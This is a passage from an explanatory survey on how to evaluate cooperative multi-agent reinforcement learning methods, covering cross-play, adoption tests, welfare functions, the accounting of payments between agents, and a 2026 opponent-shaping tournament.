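Player 2 always does better by choosing right in game 1 and left in game 2. The equilibrium is therefore (down, right) in game 1 and (up, left) in game 2. If player 1 can't see player 2's payoffs, it can't tell the games apart. In game 2, player 2 can then behave as it would in game 1 until player 1 settles on down. This raises player 2's payoff from 9 to 10 and cuts player 1's from 6 to 1. So no pair of algorithms can reach the equilibrium payoffs in both games without giving player 2 a reason to pretend that game 2 is game 1.

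Shah and Marden prove a related result for agents that see only their own actions and payoffs. No algorithm of this type can lead groups to the highest total payoff in every game of the class they study and also leave no agent with a reason to switch to another algorithm. In their proof, one agent uses reward shaping to exploit its partner, by running the group's algorithm on altered payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the agent replaces its own 0.8 with 0.9, its 0.5 with 0.02 and its 0.2 with 0.01. The apparent total payoff is then 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.52 for mutual cooperation and 0.9 for exploiting the partner, which is the highest of any outcome. The algorithm therefore leads the partner to cooperate while the agent defects. The agent's real payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the partner's falls from 0.5 to 0.

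The theorem doesn't cover methods such as LOLA and inequity aversion, which use information about co-players. But it suggests a switch that every adoption test should include, in which one agent keeps the learning rule and changes only its training reward.

Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, measure the temptation to switch with a **rationality ratio**, the highest payoff an agent can get by leaving an algorithm divided by its payoff from following it. Among the three idealised methods above, the ratio is 5/3 for the prosocial method, 3 for the selfish one and 1 for the reciprocal one. The ratio doesn't measure the effect on other agents. The selfish method has a higher ratio than the prosocial one, even though an agent that leaves the selfish pair helps its partner and one that leaves the prosocial pair severely harms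 its partner. Adding a constant to every payoff also changes the ratio, and the ratio is meaningless when payoffs are negative. Reporting each agent's gain or loss in points avoids these problems.

### Agents that cooperate in different ways

Two agents that are both willing to cooperate can still fail to do so because they have learned different ways of cooperating. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tested for this by comparing self-play and cross-play in four games. Two were symmetric dilemmas, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Coin Game. The other two were asymmetric bargaining games, in which all players would benefit from an agreement but prefer different agreements.

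The simpler bargaining game is a repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the higher total and Stravinsky the equal split. Nobody gains from a mismatch, so this is not a social dilemma.

The other bargaining game is a variant of Coin Game with two special coins. Both players must step on the "cooperation" coin together to collect it, and only the player of the matching colour can collect the "disagreement" coin. Always sharing the cooperation coin maximises the total reward but benefits one player more. Letting the other player sometimes take the disagreement coin is fairer.

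The researchers tested LOLA and variants of approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). An amTFT agent learns one policy for cooperating and another for punishing, and starts punishing when it detects a defection. Its cooperative policy maximises a welfare function, which combines both players' payoffs into one number. One variant maximised the total payoff, and another subtracted a penalty for inequality from that total.

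In the prisoner's dilemma and Coin Game, agents generally kept cooperating with partners from other training runs. In the bargaining games, scores fell slightly in cross-play when both agents had the same welfare function, and sharply when they had different ones. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, but in Bach or Stravinsky, different runs settled on different concerts. If half the runs settle on each concert, pairs that trained together always coordinate, and the two players' payoffs average 3 and 1.5. Pairs matched at random across runs coordinate only half the time, so both averages are halved.

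The results for amTFT in the asymmetric Coin Game show that the players' roles matter too. A score of 1 is the best possible result under one of the two welfare functions, and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate. A "flexible" agent accepts both functions:

| First player | Second player: total payoff | Second player: inequality-averse | Second player: flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total payoff** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
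| **Inequality-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Flexible** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Disagreement did severe harm when the disadvantaged player followed the fairer rule and its partner maximised the total (0.12), but almost none when the rules were exchanged (0.92). The likely reason is that only the disadvantaged player takes extra coins under the fairer rule, and its partner mistakes this for defection and punishes it. With the rules exchanged, the disadvantaged player does not take the extra coins, so there is nothing to punish. The average of the two scores, 0.52, describes neither case, so a cross-play experiment in an asymmetric game should report each assignment of roles separately.

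Some of the researchers' choices may have made the results look cleaner. They picked the settings that worked best in self-play. In Bach or Stravinsky, they discarded amTFT runs that were meant to maximise the total payoff but learned the equal split. In the asymmetric Coin Game, they discarded LOLA runs in which neither agent learned to collect coins. A designer deploying these methods would encounter such failures, so researchers should report how many runs they leave out.

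### Flexibility and exploitability

A flexible amTFT agent first checks whether its partner is following another welfare function that the agent accepts. If so, the agent picks again at random from those it accepts, and it punishes only real defection. In the case that scored 0.12, the score rose to 0.91 when the first player was made flexible and to 0.69 when the second player was.

But a flexible agent lets a stubborn partner choose the terms. In Bach or Stravinsky, suppose that two flexible agents end up at each concert half the time, and that a flexible agent always gives way to a stubborn one. Ignoring the time this takes, the owners face these payoffs:

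| | Player 2 flexible | Player 2 insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

An owner gains from having a stubborn agent if the other agent is flexible, but both owners get nothing if neither agent gives way, so the owners are playing Chicken. A pair of flexible agents would do well in self-play and cross-play but fail the adoption test.

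Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off is fundamental. If following Stravinsky is an equilibrium, player 1 can't get more than 2 by insisting on Bach against a partner trained for Stravinsky. If it could, it would have a reason to leave the Stravinsky equilibrium. Making that partner more accommodating, so that a Bach player gets more than 2, therefore breaks the equilibrium. (The paper states a stricter limit, the lower of the player's payoffs under the two rules, but equilibrium alone doesn't imply it.)

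### Partners kept out of training

A designer who knows the test partners in advance can tailor an agent to them. Melting Pot guards against this by separating the rules of a game, called the substrate, from the background population of other agents. Researchers can train their agents on the substrate, but the agents meet the background population only in the test.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that tested language-model agents this way. Each scenario had one of two modes. In resident mode, a few background agents joined a majority made up of copies of the tested agent, which tested whether the group's cooperation survived newcomers. In visitor mode, the tested agent joined a majority of background agents and had to work out their conventions. If the background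 agents use method A and the visitor uses method B, visitor mode is equivalent to the second step of the adoption test.

Held-out partners with fixed strategies are better suited to testing adaptation than shaping, because they don't learn. No set of partners can be complete. *On The Impossibility Of Learning To Cooperate With Adaptive Partner Strategies* proves that no algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner, even if each partner would cooperate with some fixed strategy. In a simple example from Brafman and Tennenholtz, one partner cooperates forever if the agent's first move is to cooperate and defects forever otherwise, while another does the reverse. The agent has to make its first move before it can tell which partner it has, and it can't undo a mistake.

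In the Concordia contest, 25 teams submitted agents for five text-based settings, including haggling over prices, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between villages. All the agents ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2 9B, and the teams wrote only the code around it, such as the code for memory and planning, so differences between models could not explain the results. The organisers tested the agents in 14 new scenarios with unfamiliar partners, and the best agents then played one another.

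With each scenario's lowest possible score set to 0 and its highest to 1, the agents averaged 0.426. Only five did significantly better than a baseline "rational" agent. Results varied widely, and in one scenario the average was close to 90% of the maximum. The expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of these skills that a scenario required: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour.

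Several participants reported much higher scores in the development scenarios than in the final ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been overfitted to the development scenarios, in which case the low average doesn't show the limit of what language models can do. The model also sometimes failed to produce a meaningful answer, and it was far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The gap between development and final scores is a reason to keep some partners hidden, since a contest using only the public scenarios would have produced the higher scores.

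## Whose payoffs should count in the score?

Tests with different partners give a payoff for every agent. To turn the results into a score, an experimenter must decide whether to count original payoffs or training rewards, and how to combine them across agents. Either decision can change which method ranks first.

### The case for original payoffs

Original payoffs mean the same thing for every method, but a designer can raise training rewards just by adding a constant. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, warn that a published ranking can be an artifact of the reward the benchmark uses. Even so, their standard protocol reports returns in integrated mode, which includes partners' payoffs.

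In the earlier Chicken example, an agent's training reward rose while its original payoff fell. The same can happen to a whole group's total. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers. Prisoner 2 has a prior conviction, which adds five years to every sentence:

| | Prisoner 2 cooperates | Prisoner 2 defects |
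|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner 1 cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **Prisoner 1 defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Suppose both prisoners are inequity-averse, with an envy strength of 1 and a guilt strength of 0.5. Prisoner 1 always has the shorter sentence, so prisoner 1 feels guilt and prisoner 2 feels envy. Prisoner 1 can narrow the gap by cooperating, and prisoner 2 can narrow it by defecting. With these strengths, each does so whatever the other does, and prisoner 2 ends up exploiting prisoner 1. Compare that outcome with mutual cooperation:

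| Outcome | Original payoffs | Total | Training rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −6 | −7 | −3.5, −11 | −14.5 |
| Only prisoner 2 defects | −3, −5 | −8 | −4, −7 | −11 |

If the prisoners move from mutual cooperation to exploitation, they spend an extra year in prison between them, but their total training reward rises by 3.5, so a chart of training rewards would show the change as progress.

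Demir and colleagues' remedy is to rescale each agent's payoffs separately before comparing them. If 0 is a prisoner's worst outcome and 1 the best, both prisoners get 2/3 from mutual cooperation and 1/3 from mutual defection. Their payoffs then differ only when one exploits the other, and a guilt strength above 1 makes cooperation each prisoner's best reply when the other cooperates.

Scoring by the original objective also makes it easier to see what shaping has changed. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) trained teams of five agents to divide up twelve tasks. Some teams lost a point for each agent that had to give way because several had picked the same task. They scored teams trained with and without this penalty on task return, which excluded it. For three algorithms, the penalty reduced the conflict rate by 22.4%, 11.7% and 3.8%, while task return changed by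 less than 0.4%. If they had reported training rewards, the penalised teams would have lost points for their remaining conflicts, even though they did the tasks about as well and clashed less. The agents shared one goal, so the experiment is evidence about measurement and doesn't show how shaping works in a social dilemma.

### When the shaped reward is the real goal

Original payoffs are the wrong measure if an agent's owner cares about others. For example, a farmer who would give up some water to save a neighbour's crops might give an irrigation agent a reward that averages the two farms' payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, this farmer values mutual defection at 1 and being exploited at (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. The agent's original payoff is lower when it is exploited (0 rather than 1), but the farmer prefers that outcome.

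An experimenter therefore has to know whether the shaped reward is a goal or a training aid. The experimenter can ask the owner to choose directly between the two outcomes, with no learning involved. If a company would take (1, 1) over (0, 5), it uses the partner's payoff only as a training aid, and its agent's score should leave that payoff out.

If the owner does value the partner's payoff, the weight on that payoff is part of the problem rather than the method. The experimenter should then train and score every method, including naive learners and learning-aware agents, on the owner's real goal. The experimenter must also fix the weight before anyone sees the results, or a researcher could choose the goal that makes a favourite method look best.

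The integrated rewards in Coopetition-Gym are a harder case. Pant and Yu derived the weights in these rewards from records of how much real firms depended on each other, but a firm can depend on another without caring about its payoff. Sony may have needed Samsung to succeed only because Sony's own later profits depended on it, and those profits belong in Sony's original payoff.

Even weights that do express the owners' values can distort a group score. With Sony's weight of 0.86 and Samsung's of 0.64, the two integrated rewards add up to

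1.86 × Samsung's payoff + 1.64 × Sony's payoff

so a point for Samsung counts for more than a point for Sony, simply because Sony cares more about its partner. An owner's full values are the right basis for deciding whether that owner should adopt a method. For the group total, it is better to count each original payoff once.

### Sum, minimum or product?

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that there is nothing to choose when a game has only one agent, because every welfare function comes down to maximising that agent's payoff. The same is true if all agents receive an identical payoff. In other games, an experimenter has to pick a function, and three are common:

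- **Utilitarian welfare** is the sum, V₁ + V₂.
- **Egalitarian welfare** is the minimum, min(V₁, V₂).
- **Nash welfare** is the product of the gains, (V₁ − d₁)(V₂ − d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement payoffs, which the players get if cooperation fails.

The asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game of Stastny and colleagues separates all three. The disagreement payoffs are zero, because players who miss each other get nothing. Besides always meeting at one concert, the two players could toss a fair coin that both can see and go wherever it sends them:

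| Outcome | Expected payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Fair coin | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

A fair coin maximizes the product of the expected payoffs. If the coin picks Bach with probability p, the expected payoffs are 2 + 2p and 2 − p. Their product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which is highest at p = 1/2.

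The players must actually flip a coin to get this result. If half of a method's training runs settle on one concert and half on the other, the payoffs also average (3, 1.5), but the product is 4 in every run. An experimenter who averages the payoffs before multiplying would get 4.5 and credit the method with a compromise that no pair of agents made.

**The sum and the minimum depend on the units of the payoffs.** Dividing player 1's payoffs by four does not change how the game is played, but Bach becomes (1, 1) and Stravinsky (0.5, 2). Stravinsky now has the higher sum and Bach the higher minimum, which reverses both rankings. The fair coin still has the highest product, so Nash welfare is useful when agents' payoffs have no common unit.

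The product of the players' payoffs can also rank outcomes wrongly, because two negative payoffs multiply to a positive number. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2, the products are 1 and 4, so defection scores higher. Subtracting the disagreement payoff of −2 from each player's payoff before multiplying gives 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection.

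Some outcomes are bad under any reasonable welfare function. Stastny and colleagues give the example of choosing between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). An impartial function ignores which player is which, so it treats (1, 11) and (11, 1) as equal. Both players get less from (11, 1) than from (15, 10), so any impartial function that rises with the players' payoffs must rank (15, 10) above (1, 11).

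The choice has large effects in grid games too. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, changed Coin Game so that 15 coins in 16 are green. Each green coin that the red agent takes brings it 1 point and leaves the green agent 3 points worse off, counting the missed coin. For every 16 coins, the possible divisions include:

| Green coins taken by red | Green agent | Red agent | Sum | Product |
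|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 | **16** | 15 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 12 | **27** |
| 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 20.25 |

The top row has the highest possible sum, the middle row the highest product, and the bottom row the highest minimum. Full equality reduces the pair's total from 16 points to 9, so agents that never pick up each other's coins could rank first or last depending on the welfare function.

Kim and Sycara's method, FCGrad, gives each agent two gradients, one for its own return and one for the group's average. When they conflict, the agent follows the gradient for whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other. In the altered Coin Game, FCGrad had a higher minimum return than any baseline, and the two agents' returns were almost equal. In Cleanup, its average return was about the same as that of agents trained on the common reward, but its minimum was higher.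 Under the common reward, one agent mostly cleaned while another took over the apple picking. Average returns alone would not have shown this difference between the methods. The results come from four random seeds.

### The normalised score

Stastny and colleagues needed one score for games with different payoffs, but thought it would be arbitrary to pick a single welfare function. They therefore used several functions and took the most favourable result:

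score = max over w of [w(outcome) − w(failure)] / [w(best outcome) − w(failure)]

Here w runs over a chosen set of welfare functions, and failure is the outcome where cooperation breaks down, so a perfect score is 1.

With the sum and the minimum as the set, Bach scores max(5/5, 1/2) = 1, and Stravinsky scores max(4/5, 2/2) = 1. This score is sensible for testing whether agents can reach some reasonable agreement, but it doesn't show which agreement they reached or who gained from it. Player 2 gets twice as much at Stravinsky as at Bach, yet a method that always leads to Bach ties with one that always leads to Stravinsky.

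The score also depends on which functions are in the set. The fair coin scores max(4.5/5, 1.5/2) = 0.9, but adding Nash welfare to the set raises its score to 1. Adding a function can never lower a score, so a researcher who adds enough of them could make almost any efficient outcome look perfect. A paper that uses this score should therefore name the functions in the set and report each one's value and both players' payoffs alongside the score.

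### Efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace

Welfare functions use only the final payoffs. To describe how a group got there, many researchers use four measures from Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. The game was an early version of Harvest, in which agents could fire a beam that removed another agent from play for 25 steps. For N agents with returns Rᵢ in an episode of T steps, the measures are:

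| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| **Efficiency** | Σ Rᵢ / T |
| **Equality** | 1 − ΣΣ \|Rᵢ − Rⱼ\| / (2N Σ Rᵢ) |
| **Sustainability** | Average time step at which agents collect rewards |
| **Peace** | Average number of agents not in time-out |

Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can track a group with mixed incentives, and their results support this. As twelve agents learned to harvest faster, they began to deplete the orchard, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. Efficiency and sustainability later recovered to slightly above their original levels, so the group would appear to have solved its dilemma if judged by efficiency alone. But peace kept falling because the agents had learned to knock one another out of the game, which left fewer of them harvesting at any time.

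**Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It doesn't measure how large the returns are, so mutual defection in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma scores a perfect 1. In Kim and Sycara's Harvest experiment, inequity-averse agents had the most equal returns of seven methods, with a Gini coefficient of 0.087, but their returns were poor.

The range of the measure depends on the number of agents. If one agent gets everything, equality is 1/N, which is 0.5 for a pair and 0.1 for a group of ten. Negative returns can take it outside this range. In the altered Coin Game, Kim and Sycara report a Gini coefficient of 0.509 for selfish learners, above the two-agent limit of 0.5, so some returns must have been negative. The payoffs may explain this, because if both agents grab coins indiscriminately and each collect half of each colour, then for every 16 coins the green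 agent averages 8 − 15 = −7 and the red agent 8 − 1 = 7.

**Sustainability** is usually low when agents strip the orchard early, but a higher value isn't always better, because agents that waited until the end of the episode and then ate everything would score higher than agents that harvested steadily. **Peace** applies only to games with a time-out beam, and a low value can mean that agents attack one another or that they punish over-harvesting.

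Group averages can also hide who is attacking whom. Demir and colleagues ran Harvest with five agents that earned 1.5 points per apple and five that earned 0.5. With social value orientation, the two types fired their beams about equally often, but high earners spent more time out of play. The low earners had learned to target them because that narrowed the gap in rewards. The researchers could see this only because they calculated peace separately for each type. The difference disappeared when they compared each agent's rewards with its own range and made two other changes to the method.

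### How to count payments between agents

Some methods let agents give reward to one another. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) adds gifting to the agents' set of actions. To score such a method, an experimenter has to know whether a gift moves reward from one agent to another or creates new reward.

In the zero-sum version of gifting, the giver loses what the recipient gains. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) formally requires the changes to all agents' payoffs to add up to zero. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) also describes a budget version, in which each agent has a fixed allowance per episode that it can only give away. Gifts from this allowance don't reduce the giver's payoff, so they increase the total payoff.

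Outside institutions can make payments too. In the model of Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, an institution spends g to raise a cooperator's payoff by a × g or to lower a defector's payoff by a × g, where a measures how efficient the spending is. The four cases compare as follows:

| Payment | Target's payoff | Payer's payoff | Total |
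|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum gift | +g | −g | 0 |
| Gift from a fixed budget | +g | 0 | +g |
| Institutional reward | +ag | −g | (a − 1)g |
| Institutional punishment | −ag | −g | −(1 + a)g |

The score has to include the payoff of anyone who pays the agents. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) counts the payoff of a principal, such as an insurer, that pays an agent to act in a certain way. The payment cancels out of social welfare because the principal loses what the agent gains. If an experimenter counted only the agents' payoffs, the same payment would look like new reward.

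**A worked example.** Suppose that in the two-player Escape Room game, the player who leaves pays the player at the lever 2 points:

| How the payment is counted | Player who leaves | Player at the lever | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 10 | −1 | 9 | −1 |
| As a transfer | 8 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| As new reward | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |

The best possible sum in this game is 9, so a reported 11 would mean the payment was counted for the recipient but not deducted from the payer. Leaving out a true transfer doesn't change the sum but does change the minimum, the product and equality.

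In LIO, giving reward to another agent raises the recipient's training reward without lowering the one that trains the giver's policy. Yang and colleagues penalise giving only when training the function that sets the amounts. In their simpler baselines, which treat giving as an ordinary action, the giver loses the full amount. Comparing training rewards would therefore favour LIO, and Yang and colleagues avoid this by comparing the rewards from the game itself.

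Leaving payments out of the score can still make a trade look like exploitation. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the learner cooperated, the LIO agent defected, and their total was near −3. In the original payoffs, the LIO agent gets 0 and the learner gets −3. But if the LIO agent actually gave the learner 1.5 points, each would have −1.5, better than the −2 each gets from mutual defection.

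Researchers disagree about whether gifts should count towards fairness. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) uses zero-sum gifts, where "what I give is what I lose". According to Kim and Sycara, that work measures fairness after adding the gifts. Kim and Sycara count only rewards from the task, since an agent that cleans the river all day in Cleanup never collects an apple, whatever it receives from others. Gifts should count if the agent's owner can use them, as with money that reaches a robot's owner, but not if they are only numbers in the training code.

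A promised payment can change behaviour even if it is never made. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) gives a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets −2. Defecting has no advantage if both players make a binding promise to pay the other 1 point for exploiting them, and a slightly larger promise makes cooperation strictly better. Both players then cooperate and no points change hands, so their payoffs are the same before and after payments.

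Inefficient payments can produce full cooperation and still lower total welfare. Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2, and only 40% of what an institution spends reaches the cooperator. The institution then has to spend at least 2.5 points per cooperator to offset that loss. At that minimum, each act of cooperation creates 1 point but 1.5 points of spending are lost, so welfare is 0.5 points per player lower than if everybody defected and the institution spent nothing.

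Nguyen and colleagues likewise find that the spending that maximises cooperation doesn't necessarily maximise welfare, but part of this result depends on how they count welfare. When a = 1, a reward doesn't directly change the total, yet their welfare measure still falls once the reward passes a certain size. This is because their formula adds up welfare only while a population contains both cooperators and defectors. Large rewards shorten that period by bringing the population to full cooperation sooner, and the formula doesn't count the payoffs earned after that.

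## What did a 2026 tournament of opponent-shaping methods show?

In 2026, Lee and colleagues published a tournament that used many of the controls described so far. They paired different methods, scored them by the original payoffs, listed what each method could observe, and checked their implementations against earlier results. Their own method, DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), came first overall but won only one of the five games, and its rank in another depended on which other methods entered.

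DUOS is a small neural network that takes an agent's record of its last match and outputs a change to the agent's policy. Lee and colleagues trained the network in advance to maximise lifetime return, then froze it. In the tournament, each DUOS agent began every lifetime with a random policy, so anything the agent learned came from the network's updates.

### Format and scores

The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, Chicken, a Stag Hunt and Coin Game. In the four matrix games, each pair of agents played 128 lifetimes of 50 matches, with 20 rounds per match. A method's score was its average payoff per round against every method except itself. To combine the games, Lee and colleagues rescaled each one so that the best entrant got 1 and the worst got 0:

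| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.815 |
| Shaper | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.713 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.614 |
| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.391 |
| LOLA, fitted model | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.87 | – | – |
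| POLA, fitted model | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.93 | – | – |
| M-FOS, history version | 0.29 | 0.75 | – | – | – | – |
| Reciprocator | 0.16 | – | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| COALA-PG | 0.00 | – | – | – | – | – |

Only the four methods that played all five games have an overall rank. DUOS came first, second, third, fifth and third in the five games, an average place of 2.8. Shaper came third, first, fifth, third and first, an average of 2.6. DUOS leads on mean score, but ranking by average place would put Shaper first.

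Earning more than a partner had little to do with achieving a high average score. In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS earned less than its partner in six of eight pairings and still had the highest average. In the Stag Hunt, it earned more than its partner in all six pairings and came fifth of seven. A player can earn more than its partner in that game only by hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, which pays the player 3 and the partner 0. Both would have earned 4 by hunting stag together.

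DUOS's third place in Coin Game probably did not come from opponent shaping. The version used for this game could only multiply an ordinary policy-gradient step by a number between −1 and 1, and training settled on values of 0.99 to 1.00, so the DUOS entrant was almost exactly a naive learner. It scored 0.048 per step, while the official naive learner, which used PPO, scored −0.289. The gap of 0.34 between these two essentially naive learners is larger than Shaper's 0.29 lead over DUOS, so the choice of ordinary learning algorithm may matter as much in this game as learning awareness does.

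### What the entrants could observe

Lee and colleagues published a table of what each method could use during the tournament. For the matrix games, it comes to this:

| Method | Partner's actions | Partner's policy | Partner's payoffs | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Last match | No | No | Own payoffs and policy |
| M-FOS | No | Yes | No | Own policy |
| M-FOS, history version | Last match | No | No | Own policy |
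| Shaper, COALA-PG | Every round | No | No | None |
| LOLA, POLA | Last match | Fitted | Yes | Assumed learning rule, exact returns |
| Reciprocator | In practice matches | Yes | Yes | 2,048 practice matches per update |
| Naive learner | No | Yes | No | Exact returns |

Even the naive learner read its partner's policy, which let it compute the exact gradient of its own return. When a partner remembered more than one round, the methods that read policies received an approximation of its policy based on one round of memory. Reciprocator's unscored practice matches came to 40,960 rounds per update, about 41 times as many as in a whole scored lifetime.

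This access was unequal, mostly to DUOS's disadvantage, which makes its result more impressive. Shaper and COALA-PG had even less information, since they did not receive their own payoffs in advance.

Comparing the two versions of M-FOS gives a rough idea of how much access to the partner's policy helped. Giving M-FOS a record of the last match instead of the partner's policy lowered its score in the prisoner's dilemma from 1.91 to 1.73, but raised its score in matching pennies slightly, from 0.01 to 0.04. The two versions also use different networks, so the change of input may not be the only cause of these differences.

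DUOS may also have benefited from its training partners. Before Lee and colleagues added specially trained exploiters, the mixture was 40% copies of DUOS, 40% naive learners and 20% agents that almost always played the same action. M-FOS and Shaper trained only with naive learners, but seven of the eight partners each met in the prisoner's dilemma were of other types. Lee and colleagues suggest that this narrow training explains why neither method swerved in Chicken. Retraining M-FOS on DUOS's mixture would show how much of DUOS's lead comes from its training partners.

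A larger training budget is a less likely explanation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the DUOS rule trained on about 1 million lifetimes and its exploiters on at least 1.8 million more. M-FOS trained on 4.2 million and Shaper on 10 million, though Shaper's lifetimes were half as long. DUOS also ranked first in this game before training with any exploiters, scoring 2.16 compared with 2.18 afterwards.

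### Which methods passed the reproduction checks?

Researchers who enter their own method in a tournament have little incentive to get the best out of its rivals. Lee and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce earlier results before admitting the other methods. They wrote down each check and its pass rule before running it, with the exception of one extra test of COALA-PG. These are some of the checks for the prisoner's dilemma:

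| Method | Requirement | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | Score within 0.1 of the published −0.51 against a naive learner | −0.48 and −0.47 | Entered |
| Shaper | Average payoff of at least 3.15 | 2.97 | Entered with a warning |
| Reciprocator | Shape a naive learner on at least 5 of 8 seeds | 0 with the paper's formula, 8 with the released code | Entered using the code |
| COALA-PG | Reproduce two training experiments | One reproduced | Entered in this game only |
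| LOQA | Learn the published policy on at least 2 of 3 seeds | 1 with the paper's settings, 0 with the code's | Excluded |
| Advantage Alignment | Learn the published policy | 0 of 6 seeds | Excluded |

The most striking result is Reciprocator's. A team working only from the published formula would have entered an agent that never shaped its partner, and might have concluded that the idea was worthless. Lee and colleagues used the released code, so the tournament is evidence about that program and weaker evidence about the equation in the paper.

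Shaper's shortfall may have lowered its tournament score, but probably not by enough to change the overall winner. If Shaper had matched DUOS in the prisoner's dilemma and every other score had stayed the same, its mean would have risen from 0.713 to 0.787, still below the winner's 0.815.

The two exclusions are weaker evidence about the methods themselves. With only three seeds, a method that works in 80% of runs would still fail a two-out-of-three test about 10% of the time. LOQA's published description also leaves room for error, because Aghajohari and colleagues give the training length as 7,000 iterations in a figure caption and 4,500 in the text. The difference could matter because they report that training for too long makes the agent less likely to retaliate.

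Duque and colleagues reported that Advantage Alignment learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, averaged over ten seeds. They released no code for that experiment, and the paper doesn't give the payoffs, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method on LOQA's code and tried two sets of payoffs. The rebuilt method failed its check. LOQA had also failed its own check, so a fault in the shared code could have caused both failures.

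Other researchers have applied Advantage Alignment to an investment game (*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*) and used it to train language models (*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, 2025). Its absence from the tournament therefore shows only that one team couldn't reproduce one result, and how well the method would rank in these games is unknown.

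Some checks were inconclusive. To pass the one in Coin Game, Reciprocator had to make a naive learner collect mostly its own coins. Reciprocator passed, but in one of two control runs, a pair of naive learners reached the same threshold without it. Reciprocator's shaping also takes about 25 episodes to appear, and a Coin Game lifetime in the tournament had only 16. Lee and colleagues marked this entry as doubtful and recomputed the scores without it, which left the order of the other four unchanged.

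### The frozen-policy control

A high score against a naive learner doesn't prove that an agent shaped it. The agent might have found one good policy to which the learner's best reply is to cooperate. Lee and colleagues tested this by taking DUOS's policy from the last match of each lifetime and holding it fixed from the first match of a new one. The naive learner started with the same policy as before:

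| | DUOS keeps learning | DUOS's final policy throughout |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner's cooperation, last match** | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| **DUOS's payoff per round, last match** | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| **DUOS's payoff per round, whole lifetime** | 3.96 | 1.42 |
| **Naive learner's payoff per round, whole lifetime** | 0.90 | 1.15 |

DUOS's final policy couldn't produce the cooperation by itself, so the earlier changes in its policy must have mattered. DUOS was exploiting the naive learner. By the end, DUOS cooperated in only 16.4% of rounds, and the naive learner averaged less than the 1 point per round it could have guaranteed by always defecting.

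The control doesn't show whether DUOS was responding to this partner. A fixed schedule of policies, generous at first and harsher later, might have worked equally well. An experimenter could test this by replaying the policies from one lifetime, in order, against a naive learner with a different starting point. Two DUOS agents playing each other both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds and in 99.8% of the final ones, which is some evidence that DUOS responds to its partner.

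The naive learner in the tournament took larger steps than any learner DUOS had trained against, so DUOS hadn't simply memorised how to handle it. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS had trained against exactly this learner but earned slightly less against it than DUOS did (3.88 versus 3.96).

### How rank depended on the field

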